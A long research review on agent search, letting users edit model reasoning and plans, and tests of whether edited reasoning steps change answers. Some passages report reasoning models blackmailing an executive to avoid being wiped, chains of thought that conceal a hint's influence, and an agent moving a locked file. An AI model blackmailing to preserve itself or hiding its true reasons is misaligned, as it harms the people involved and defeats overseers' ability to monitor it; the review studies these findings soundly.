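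An agent can also search without backtracking. Zainullina and colleagues trained an evaluator to score several proposed actions before any of them ran, and the agent carried out only the best one. This adds little computation, because the model reads its long history once and writes a few short alternatives. On 50 software problems, the method raised the success rate of a 72-billion-parameter model from 22.8% to 32.4%. Combining it with choosing the best of ten complete runs raised the rate to 44.1%. Choosing among complete runs requires a fresh copy of the environment for each run, and ten runs of a shopping task could place ten orders.

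### When a single loop does as well

Some failures can be fixed just by trying again. The agent that scored 22.8% above already used a retry rule, which restarted it up to ten times until it submitted a solution. Without the rule, the same model scored 16.2%, but GPT-4o scored 22.0% with or without it.

When tests can check the result, a developer can try the simple strategies that *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) compares with LATS on HumanEval. One retries until a program passes the example tests, another raises the temperature with each attempt, and a third switches to a more expensive model after a failure. The third was slightly less accurate than using GPT-4 throughout, because some programs from cheaper models passed the example tests but failed the final tests.

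A tree may also add nothing even on long tasks. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026), which plans with a tree of goals and alternatives, completed 40.1% of 281 WebArena tasks with the model Kimi-K2. AgentOccam completed 39.9% in less time.

The comparison of TreeFlex with plain ReAct on research questions suggests that a tree's extra computation is most worthwhile on hard questions. Both methods used a trained 4-billion-parameter model and searched a fixed collection of documents. On easy questions, ReAct was right 90.5% of the time and TreeFlex 92.7%. On the hardest, ReAct was right 3.9% of the time and TreeFlex 13.4%. Overall, TreeFlex scored 48.8% with about 30 searches and page reads per question, while a vote over five ReAct runs scored 44.0% with 27.

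Retrying helped so little because the ReAct runs kept finding the same material. Eight runs together opened only 5.3 different documents per question and read 34% of the relevant ones, no more than a single TreeFlex run did. A developer can check for this by counting the different pages or files that repeated runs open. If the runs open different ones and a test can detect success, retries are probably enough. If they keep opening the same few, a tree can help more, provided the program can safely return to an earlier state.

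## Letting users read and edit the steps

In all of these systems, a program or a model decides when to abandon a step. A user who reads the steps could also abandon one, or correct it and let the model continue from there. For this to help, the product has to give the user access to the steps, the user has to notice which are wrong, and the correction has to improve the result.

### What products show and what users can change

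Most commercial products show the model's reasoning but don't let users change it. According to their documentation, OpenAI gives developers a summary of the reasoning but not the raw text, and Google does the same for Gemini. With Claude 4 models, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a separate model writes the summary, and the thinking model is not given it. A user who finds a mistake in such a summary can only point it out in a new message, which adds a correction to the context but leaves the original reasoning unchanged.

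Open models give users more control. Anyone who runs DeepSeek-R1 can read the whole chain of reasoning, edit it, put it back between the reasoning tags, and have the model write its answer from the edited version. Developers used to have some of this control over Claude's visible replies through prefill, which let them write the start of a reply, but they couldn't combine it with extended thinking. Anthropic dropped support for prefill with the Claude 4.6 models in early 2026.

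Plans and actions are easier for users to control. Google's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, shows its plan first and lets the user edit it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asks for permission before actions with real consequences, and the user can interrupt it or take over its browser.

| What the product shows | What the user can change |
| --- | --- |
| Summary of the reasoning | Nothing directly; a correction has to go into a new message |
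| Full reasoning of an open model | Any part of the text, before the model writes its answer |
| Plan | The steps, usually only before the work starts |
| Proposed action | Whether it runs and, in some products, its details |
| Work in progress | The user can stop it, add an instruction or take over |

### Two early demonstrations

The ReAct paper's claim that people can correct an agent by editing its thoughts rests on a single ALFWorld run. The agent had failed after including an invented fact in one of its thoughts. When a person deleted the invented fact and added hints to a later thought, the agent completed the task. Doing the task by hand would have meant typing dozens of actions.

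The ALFWorld agent used greedy decoding, so it would almost certainly have failed again without the edits. But the hints may have mattered more than the deletion, and an ordinary message containing the same hints might have worked just as well. Yao and colleagues presented the run as an example and left systematic study to later work.

In *AI Chains* (2022), Tongshuang Wu, Michael Terry and Carrie Cai tested a related idea with 20 people. They divided a writing task into several model calls, fed the output of each call into the next prompt, and let users edit the text in between. This improved the results and made people feel more in control than when they used the same model through a single prompt. Edits always reached the next step because the next call received only the edited version of the text. A reasoning model that writes all its steps in one go has no gaps between calls in which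 users could make such edits.

### Users report more control

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a program that displays DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as a tree of short notes. The branches are topics within one chain of reasoning, not competing alternatives as in Tree-of-Thought. GPT-4o sorts the reasoning into topics and marks the points where the user's circumstances matter, and Hippo pauses there for a comment. Users can also add notes and edit, delete or regenerate existing ones. Hippo then puts the edited reasoning back between the tags that mark R1's reasoning, and R1 writes the answer.

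Sixteen people used both Hippo and a simpler version that showed the reasoning as plain text. They could edit the reasoning in both. The questions were everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. The table shows average ratings out of 7. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equal.

| Statement | Plain text | Hippo | Probability |
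| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I could easily control the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| I could make sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| I was aware of the assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| I feel confident about my decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| I am satisfied with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| I could see myself using this | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |

The study compared Hippo with editable text, which is a harder test than comparing it with an ordinary chatbot. People could change the reasoning in both versions, so Hippo's higher control rating probably came mostly from its layout and pauses. One participant said of the plain version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start."

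The statement about control concerns the reasoning steps, not the answer, and nobody scored the answers. Satisfaction with the answers didn't clearly rise, but Pang and colleagues sized the study to detect differences of about 0.8 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one. The increase in confidence is also weak evidence, because they tested nine ratings and one could easily have a p-value just below 0.05 by chance. If the increase is real, it could be harmful, because people might add their own mistakes to the reasoning and become more certain of them, a risk Pang and colleagues mention.

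One participant commented that a friend tended to "gaslight", and this evidently influenced the answer, which included advice on what to do if the friend did so. Adding the same comment to the original question would probably have had a similar effect, but the study didn't test this.

*CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) lets people edit a map of their own reasoning instead of the model's. As the user chats, the program picks out beliefs, constraints, preferences and facts, and links those that depend on one another. For example, group size affects the type of accommodation, which affects the budget. The user can correct any item or link, and the model uses the map in its replies.

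Twelve experienced users planned trips, a fitness routine and a course of study. They used this system for one pair of tasks and an ordinary chat with the same model, GPT-5.3, for the other. Partway through each task, a researcher introduced three conflicting constraints to make them revise their plans. The combined rating for trust and control was 3.25 out of 7 with the chat and 5.71 with the map. General usability scores didn't differ, but people found the map more mentally demanding.

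This comparison favours the map more than Hippo's study design favoured its tree. The questionnaire covered things the map was built to do, such as showing how ideas depend on each other, which a plain chat has no feature for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of plan quality.

In the study's logs, some participants hardly edited the map and did nearly everything by typing in the chat. They still described the map as giving them control over the model. They may be partly right, because someone who sees a wrong assumption on the map can correct it in the chat, but their answers mean that a high control rating doesn't show that people used the map's editing controls.

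### What editing does to the result

The largest of these studies, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), measured results from 248 people who used an agent built on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. The researchers assigned each person to one of four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could edit the plan, one could check and correct each action, one could do both, and one could do neither.

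The table shows how often the agent's actions were correct. The first three tasks started with a flawed plan and the last three with a correct one.

| Task | Neither | Edit plan | Check actions | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two currency exchanges | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
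| Return flight | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages don't differ clearly. Editing helped with the currency exchanges, where the initial plan had put two transactions into one step. The agent took only one action per step, so it always missed one of the transactions. Users could fix this by splitting the step, as the tutorial had taught them, but few did so successfully.

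Editing also made good plans worse. He et al. rated every plan from 1 to 5, and all three plans that had started at 5 scored lower on average after people could edit them. In the alarm task, success also fell, from 95% to 75% when the agent ran the plan unsupervised and from 89% to 82% when users also checked the actions. These figures make editing look slightly better than it was, because the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans.

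Checking the agent's actions made a clear difference only for the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who could see the choice could reject it. Users are well placed to catch this kind of mistake because they know what they asked for.

Current models write better plans than GPT-3.5, but that doesn't necessarily make editing safer. If people make correct plans worse when they edit them, they will have more chances to do so with a model that writes more correct plans.

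The study measured trust, confidence and workload, but not how much control people felt they had. Involvement in planning made people less confident about the plan, and involvement in execution made them less confident about the outcome. Involvement also increased their workload. Hippo was associated with higher confidence, but its users were making personal decisions with no correct answer to compare against.

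*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger benefit, but with users simulated by language models. Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research prototype in which the user can edit the agent's plan, interrupt its work and take over its browser. The agent alone completed 30.3% of 162 tasks from the GAIA test. It completed 51.9% when working with a simulated user that had a human-written solution to each task and instructions not to reveal the answer.

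This shows how much an agent can gain from someone who already knows how to solve the problem, which real users rarely do. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, so not all of the gain came from guiding the agent. When the simulated user had no solution but ran on a stronger model than the agent's, the success rate was 42.6%.

Mozannar and colleagues also observed 12 real people using the prototype for an hour, without a comparison system. The participants gave it a usability score of 74.58 out of 100, and five said they would like to use it frequently. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people plan holidays, make slides and budget $2,000 with two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. That study had no comparison either, and its main contribution is a list of the difficulties people ran into.

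| Study | People | Compared with | Sense of control | Quality of the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI Chains* | 20 | Single prompt | Higher | Higher |
| Pang and colleagues | 16 | Editable plain text | Higher | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | 12 | Ordinary chat | Higher, combined with trust | Not measured |
| He and colleagues | 248 | Automatic agent | Not measured | No consistent gain |
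| Mozannar and colleagues | 12 | Nothing | Interviews only | Measured only with simulated users |
| Shome and colleagues | 31 | Nothing | Interviews only | Not scored |

Only the oldest study measured both how much control people felt they had and how good their results were, and it found that both improved. The later studies measured one or the other, so they can't show whether the people who felt more in control also got better results.

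### Plans that look right

Users can't fix flaws they don't notice. He et al. asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, an average of 87% of people trusted a plan, whether it was flawed or correct.

Letting people edit the plans didn't help them judge which ones to trust. They correctly trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one about half the time, the same score they would have got by trusting all six original plans. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they were neatly organized and covered most of the request. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

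*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether people can tell which plan will help them. The study's 126 participants answered mathematics and trivia questions by following plans that language models had written. For each question, a participant saw two plans and chose the one that looked more helpful. The program then assigned one of the two at random, regardless of the choice, and recorded the participant's accuracy and speed.

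Across 300 questions, the plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one 52.0% of the time in mathematics and 55.7% in trivia, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o did slightly better as a judge, at 58.7% and 56.3%.

Some of this poor agreement comes from how it was measured. The study recorded only about seven attempts per plan (4,388 attempts with 600 plans), so it must sometimes have mislabelled which plan was more helpful. Such errors push the agreement towards 50%, as does counting ties as half a point. But people were also generally no faster or more accurate when they happened to get the plan they had chosen, and this result doesn't depend on those labels. It suggests that their choices didn't reflect what suited them personally either.

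One question was how many three-point shots a basketball player made per game on average, given 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots in each. The more popular plan started from the season totals. The other plan first divided 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, then subtracted 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-point shots, leaving 9 points, or three shots. Everyone who used the second plan got the answer right on the first attempt, compared with only 30% of those who used the popular one.

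Other flaws appeared only when someone tried to follow the plan. One trivia plan called for a single search to find the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated, and the search tool returned the wrong page. A less popular plan split this into two searches, and everyone who used it succeeded. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with unhelpful plans and found that most failed because a person or agent carried out a correct step badly.

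Participants followed these plans themselves, whereas a user of an agent approves a plan for the agent to follow. Approving a plan may well be harder, since the user also has to guess how the agent will interpret each step. In either case, the plan or interface people say they like is a poor guide to which one works.

People don't always step in, even when they can see a problem. One Magentic-UI user noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial site and decided to trust it anyway. In the study by Shome and colleagues, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent, and some didn't realize that anything had failed. Average usability scores still ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100 across tasks and agents.

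### Which steps to show

Few people read long reasoning. Of the 16 people who tried Hippo, nine said they rarely looked at a model's reasoning and two said they never did. One participant spent less than a minute skimming the plain-text version. Participants in the other studies complained about overly detailed plans and wordy logs.

Some people who used Manus and Operator wanted only the finished result, while others wanted updates so they could monitor the work. Both groups had trouble with the logs, which gave important and routine events the same format. A better default would be a short list of main steps that the user can expand. Magentic-UI does something similar by collapsing the details of each step once it is complete.

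The steps most worth showing are the ones a user can judge better than the model can. When Magentic-UI compared the cost of aquarium tickets, it assumed that the user didn't live in Washington State. The user could have corrected that quickly if the assumption had appeared next to the price. Assumptions about budgets, dates, dietary needs and the choice of source are worth showing for the same reason. Few users can check a page of code, and showing it may only make the result look more trustworthy.

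Screenshots help users review a program's actions. Several Magentic-UI users liked them because they could see what had happened while they were busy with something else. But some found them repetitive, so a program should probably keep only those taken at important points.

### When to stop and ask

An early version of Hippo asked users to confirm every note, and they quickly lost patience. The later version pauses only where GPT-4o predicts that the user's input would help, and skips a question if it is too similar to an earlier one. All 16 participants answered these questions, but they rarely edited the tree without being asked. In the plain-text version, which never paused, only four participants typed in their own experiences or opinions. Users therefore seem to contribute more when asked a question at the right moment than when simply given the option to edit.

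Users have to be able to answer the questions the program asks. When a neuroscientist asked Hippo how the brain moves memories into long-term storage, the program paused because the model was unsure about a mechanism. The neuroscientist understood why it had stopped but did not want to supply the explanation. Another user remarked that too many questions can also make the model look incompetent.

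CogInstrument uses a formula to choose its questions. Each pattern m in the user's map gets a score:

I(m) = a·uncertainty + b·centrality + c·(1 − evidence) + d·transfer risk

Centrality measures how important the pattern is to the rest of the map, and transfer risk is the danger that a pattern from an earlier task doesn't fit the new one. The developers set the weights a to d in pilot tests. The program shows the user at most one question per turn, about the highest-scoring pattern, and only if that pattern's score passes a threshold.

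Suppose the user hasn't said whether a family is travelling with small children or whether they like modern art. The program should ask about the children, because the answer affects the hotel, the transport and most of the activities, and guess about the art, which affects only one afternoon. The study didn't compare this rule with a simpler one. Two Magentic-UI users said they would rather answer several questions at once than have them spread out.

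Approvals need a different rule, because the main concern is whether the user can undo the action. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The program requests approval before every action labeled "always" and skips it for those labeled "never". For actions labeled "possibly", such as clicking a button, it uses a language model to determine whether to request approval.

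Users broadly agreed with this principle but not always with the program's choice of which actions needed approval. They wanted to approve payments and emails, but six of the 12 saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Some also disliked having to approve a plan change they had just requested. Others wanted a third option besides yes and no, such as "yes, but choose the larger size".

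### Carrying an edit through to the output

Suppose a user planning a dinner changes the number of guests from six to eight after the model has written the menu, quantities and shopping list. The menu may still be fine, but the quantities and shopping list are now wrong. If the program changes only the edited line, the model will continue from a text that contradicts itself.

The simplest solution is to delete everything after the edit and regenerate it. This is safe but slow, and it can change parts the user liked. CogInstrument instead uses the links in its map to work out what an edit affects. It makes small local changes automatically and shows larger ones to the user for approval. This method depends on the links being right, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure how accurately the program identifies them.

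The agent then has to follow the edited plan. Several Magentic-UI users found that it didn't always do so, and one complained that it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". He et al. counted 717 cases in which the plan was rated perfect, and the agent still got the task wrong in 235 of them, about a third. Nearly half of these failures involved wrong details, such as an incorrect amount, and almost all the rest involved actions that the simulation couldn't run.

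He and colleagues recommend showing users the action each step will produce while they are still editing the plan. In their currency task, a user would have seen two transactions in the plan but only one in the list of actions, which would have revealed the mistake even to someone who had forgotten the rule about one action per step.

When the user points at a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights the related notes in the tree. GPT-4o makes these links by comparing meanings, and Pang and colleagues warn that the links don't show what caused the sentence.

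Finding out whether an edit changed the answer requires generating the answer both with and without the edit. None of the studies of reasoning editors described here did this. Experiments that change a model's reasoning without involving users can test more directly whether the model follows an edited thought.

### Stopping and undoing

People edit more freely if they can undo their edits. Participants in the study by He and colleagues asked for an undo function. It would have been useful, since they pressed "delete step" 394 times and that button also removed all the details under a step. They also couldn't return to the plan once the agent had started, even if the first action showed that the plan was wrong. One participant suggested planning, testing, observing and then planning again.

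Four of the 12 Magentic-UI users wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there. Without such a feature, people tend to start over. Several users of Manus and Operator thought they would have to, because they doubted that the agent could make a small correction. One of them had asked the agent to remove a block of text from a slide, which seemed to take longer than creating the other seven slides.

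To support this, the program has to save the conversation, the plan and any files before each edit and each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does part of this by saving a checkpoint before it edits files. The user can then restore the conversation, the code or both, but the checkpoints don't cover files that the agent changed through shell commands. A program that offers undo should also show the user which actions it can't reverse.

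Users also need a way to stop the agent before it does something they would have to undo. Some participants in the study by Shome and colleagues asked for a pause or stop button, and others hesitated to send a message while the agent was working in case it lost its place. The button for taking over also caused confusion. When Operator asked one user to take over and sign in to a slide editor, the user thought Operator was handing back the whole job. A clear request would include what the user needs to do, what the agent will do afterwards and how to return control.

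Finally, the program should keep the original result next to the edited one. People in these studies sometimes made good plans worse, and a user who sees only the new result can't tell when this has happened. The two results may differ by chance rather than because of the edit, but the user can still go back to the better one.

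## Testing whether an edited step changes the answer

Experiments that rerun a model with and without an edit show that changing a single step often affects the answer less than a reader of the text would expect. The effect depends on the model, the difficulty of the task and the kind of step.

### Why an edit can fail

A user might ask a model how to travel from London to Edinburgh, and the model's reasoning might include the sentence "Flying is the fastest option". If the user would rather take the train and deletes that sentence, the model may still recommend flying, for several reasons.

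- It restates the idea in other words, such as "The flight takes only 80 minutes".
- It corrects the change. If the user replaces the sentence with "The train is faster", the model may write "Wait, the train takes over four hours".
- It relies on other steps, such as an earlier sentence about cheap fares.
- It reached the answer by a route that the text doesn't report. For example, the request may have mentioned an airport hotel, which tilted the model towards flying without ever appearing in the reasoning.

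### Rewriting the rest of the chain many times

A single chain of thought can't show what one sentence contributes, because the same prompt can lead to many different chains. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep the text before a sentence and have the model write the rest 100 times. They then compare the outcomes of runs that contain the sentence with those of runs that have something different in its place.

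One measure of a sentence's effect is Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a)), where p(a) is the share of runs that end in outcome a without the sentence and q(a) is the share with it. The result is 0 if the sentence doesn't change these shares. With two outcomes and natural logarithms, the result is about 0.002 if adding the sentence raises one outcome's share from 50% to 53%.

After a sentence is deleted, the model often writes the same idea again, which can make an important sentence look unimportant. So after each deletion, a program searches the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If the two are similar enough, the program cuts the text there and has the model continue again. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it keeps coming back. A stricter measure of the sentence's effect counts only the runs in which the idea never returned.

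In the main test, four open reasoning models played an email assistant at a company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to wipe the assistant and that he was having an affair, and in some runs the model blackmailed him. The alarming sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect (0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove, but removing them had a larger effect.

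### Edits in the model's own words

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that might discourage the model from blackmailing the executive or, in a second scenario, from exposing his secret to others. For instance, the sentences expressed doubt or ethical concern, or suggested looking for alternatives. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. All of these had small and unstable effects on the model's final action.

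Choosing among the model's own continuations worked better. The program had the model write many possible next sentences at that point and kept one with the intended meaning. These sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and eliminated the behaviour entirely for some targets.

The table shows what happened in the text right after the insertion. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

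| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Exposure: ignored | Exposure: plan changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones but barely affected the outcome. The new plan was not necessarily better. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model dropped a plan involving a passcode and considered telling others about the affair instead. A user who saw this change might think the edit had worked.

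The comparison may exaggerate the importance of using the model's own words. The published examples of handwritten sentences are general, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one calls a particular idea speculative. A more specific handwritten objection might have a greater effect. The pattern also differed in mathematics, where models ignored 9.2% of handwritten sentences but 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

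For decisions and plans, it therefore makes sense to regenerate a step several times and keep the version closest to what the user wants, instead of typing a replacement. This fails if the model never writes anything close.

### How often models recover

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested seven kinds of edit on nine open reasoning models. They cut correct chains at five points, made an edit, and had the model continue eight times.

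| Purpose | Edits |
| --- | --- |
| Harmless | A correct step by another model; a paraphrase of the whole chain so far |
| Irrelevant | Random characters; a paragraph from Wikipedia |
| Misleading | A wrong step; a false mathematical fact; the start of reasoning about another topic |

A model counted as having recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. When the edit came 30% of the way through, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered in 65.3% of cases. An 8-billion-parameter model recovered in 94.0% and QwQ-32B in 99.3%.

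In a problem about a two-digit number with a 5 placed in front of it, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying such numbers by 9. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the conditions in the problem. Such expressions of doubt made up about 15% of sentences in unedited chains. They became much more common after most edits, usually for about five sentences. Recovery also made the chains longer, by 53% to 665% on average after an inserted Wikipedia paragraph, depending on the model.

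The paraphrase did the most consistent harm, even though it kept the meaning. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style and made more mistakes. But it rewrote everything up to the cut, while the other edits changed only one step, so the amount of edited text may also have mattered.

These recovery rates come from problems that all nine models had already solved. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) show how much difficulty matters. They also corrupted one step in correct chains and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BBH is a set of harder reasoning tasks.

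| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, trained to reason | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The BBH figures are probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. In a random sample of continuations, human raters found that 24% followed the error, compared with 44% by the automatic count. The effect of difficulty is clearer in arithmetic, where the scoring is more reliable. Changing a number or an operation misled Gemma in 3.9% of GSM8K cases but in 64.5% of cases on a harder set of calculations. The size of the numerical change had little effect.

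The position of the edit also mattered. Across all three test sets, Gemma gave a wrong answer after 33.5% of edits made a quarter of the way through the reasoning and 22.5% of edits made three quarters of the way through. A user who wants an edit to change the answer therefore has a better chance if they make it early.

### Most single steps are replaceable

In the recovery experiments, everything after the edit is deleted and the model writes it again. A program can also change one step and leave the later ones in place, as Hippo does when it puts a user's edited reasoning back before the answer. Any steps that still point to the old answer then work against the edit.

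Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, made such edits to mathematical reasoning by five open models. They deleted a step, paraphrased it, or replaced it with filler of the same length. They used only problems that the models usually failed without a chain, so the chain as a whole was necessary. Even so, in the vast majority of cases, changing a single step had no meaningful effect on whether the model reached the right answer. They attribute this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps.

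They then removed as many steps as they could while keeping the answer correct. The shortest opening part of the chain that was enough for a correct answer averaged 34–64% of the steps, and the model needed only about 18–31% of the steps within that part. Multiplying these averages for each model suggests that roughly 7–19% of a full chain was enough.

Those steps are hard to identify by reading. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified steps as important or removable with at most 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations reached about 80% or more. People might do better than Gemini, but a step's apparent importance is weak evidence that editing it will change the answer.

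In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found similar redundancy when they pruned GSM8K chains from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0. Accuracy rose from 90% to 97%, but the pruning procedure used the correct answers, so the result doesn't show that shorter chains would improve accuracy on new questions.

Removing late steps is especially unlikely to change the answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning after first reaching the answer they eventually gave. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai (2026) cut steps from the end of correct chains of mathematical reasoning and forced the model to answer. On average, Zhai could remove 61–93% of the steps before the answer became wrong, depending on the model and the test set.

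### When the text leaves out the cause

A user can remove a bad reason only if the text contains it. Jia and Mu cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

Macar and colleagues studied how a hint can influence a model's answer when its chain of thought doesn't mention the hint. They gave a model exam questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They picked 40 questions on which the hint clearly raised the share of B answers, and for each found a chain that ended in B without mentioning the professor. They then copied longer and longer parts of that chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the chain.

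The model answered B more often as they copied more of the chain, and the increase was usually gradual. So the written steps influenced the answer, but they did not include what had influenced the steps themselves. A user who read such a chain would find no sentence about the professor to delete, and removing one slightly biased step would leave the others.

Similar gaps also occur without artificially planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which leading models could answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" It also gives examples of actions that a reader couldn't have predicted from the reasoning, but doesn't estimate how common they are. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied cases in which models departed from their assigned task. In GPT-4o's most common kind of failure, the reasoning discussed the document's structure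 but never mentioned the departure.

Edits can still be useful despite these findings, because changing a chain can change the answer even when the chain doesn't report the answer's real cause, as happened in the professor experiment.

### When a robust model resists a correct edit

A model's habit of doubting and rechecking steps protects its answer from false ones, but it can also undo an edit the user wanted. The model should resist a wrong edit if the user wants the right answer, but checking does not have to stop it from using a correct one. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step written by another model, one model wrote "Wait", worked out why the step was correct, and continued from it.

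The conflict arises when the user is right and the model is wrong, or when the question has no right answer. Neither von Recum and colleagues nor Jia and Mu tested these cases, because they edited only chains that had led to correct answers. Their results show how well models resist bad edits, but for someone who wants to correct a model, it matters more how readily the model accepts a good edit to a wrong chain.

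Jia and Mu's results suggest that edits have more influence on problems that are hard for the model. A user's edits can therefore help or harm the answer most on these problems, depending on whether the user is right.

Making models obey every sentence in their reasoning would be dangerous, because some sentences may come from a faulty tool or a malicious web page. Sending the user's correction as a separate instruction would be safer, so the model can tell it apart from its own draft.

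Another approach is to reduce the checking. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) uses one model to describe another's internal activations in text, edits the description so that it predicts a next step instead of a doubt, and converts the difference back into activations. Adding the result at paragraph breaks made a small model's GSM8K answers 45.8% shorter and lowered its accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points. This method changes how much the model checks in general rather than changing a particular step. Less checking might make a user's edits last longer, but Vitenko didn't test that.

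*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that these descriptions are judged by how well the activations can be rebuilt from them, which doesn't guarantee that they give the model's reasons.

### Preferences, plans and deductions

A model might be more likely to keep a user's edit to a preference than an edit to a deduction, because it can recalculate a changed sum but can't work out from the problem whether the user hates early flights. Edits to plans fall somewhere in between, since the model can rule out some plans as unworkable but often has several good ones to choose from.

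The evidence on plans is fairly encouraging. Besides the blackmail experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested an agent that had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. They made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. When they gave it the reasoning from the unlocked version instead, it moved the locked file in 43 of the 114 cases. By this report's measure, control was about 38 percentage points.

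However, the action changed in just one pair when the edit covered only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked. The rest of the reasoning still contained the old conclusion and plan, which the agent apparently followed. This supports regenerating everything that follows a corrected fact.

Replacing the whole chain of reasoning doesn't always change the answer either. A second model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed swapped reasoning in the simple version of the task but hardly responded to it when the lock had changed during the episode.

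In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues removed parts of three models' reasoning about moves in a board game, then let each model choose its move again.

| Removed text | Turns in which the move changed |
| --- | --- |
| Final decision | 0–2.1% |
| Final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| Final decision and everything about the most discussed rejected move | 0–1.2% |
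| Final decision and only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 2.5–4.5% |

The models' choice of move depended much more on whether the reasoning discussed that move at all than on predictions about what would happen several turns later. In a similar text, a user might have more influence by removing an option than by correcting a prediction about a distant consequence. But the models still made the same move in 40–68% of turns after all their written analysis of it was deleted.

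Plans also affect how long a model keeps checking. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) found that each new round of checking begins with a plan, such as trying another method. When the parts of the model that are active during planning were suppressed, the model finished sooner, mostly because it wrote less after its first answer. This intervention changed the model's internal activity, so it doesn't show that rewriting the plan in words would have the same effect.

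None of these experiments changed a user's stated preference. The closest are the inserted ethical concerns, which expressed the model's reservations rather than a user's wishes, and the STATe arguments, which mostly covered their assigned subtopics but had no unguided arguments for comparison. Editing a preference may plausibly affect the answer more than editing other kinds of steps, but these results don't establish that. A direct test would edit a preference, a plan and a deduction in the same set of chains and compare the effects. Until then, it is safer to state a preference in the request than to insert it into the reasoning, where it may contradict a request that the model can still read.

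### Measuring the control an edit gives

To test an edit, the tester needs a model whose reasoning they can change and continue.

1. Decide what counts as the intended result before running anything, such as "recommends the train". If a person or a judge model has to decide, hide which runs contain the edit.
2. Save one chain and choose the step to edit. Delete everything after that step, so that the model has to write the rest again.
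3. Prepare three versions of the text up to that point: one with the original step, one with the edit, and one with an irrelevant edit of the same length as the real one.
4. Run each version many times with the same settings, and count the intended results.
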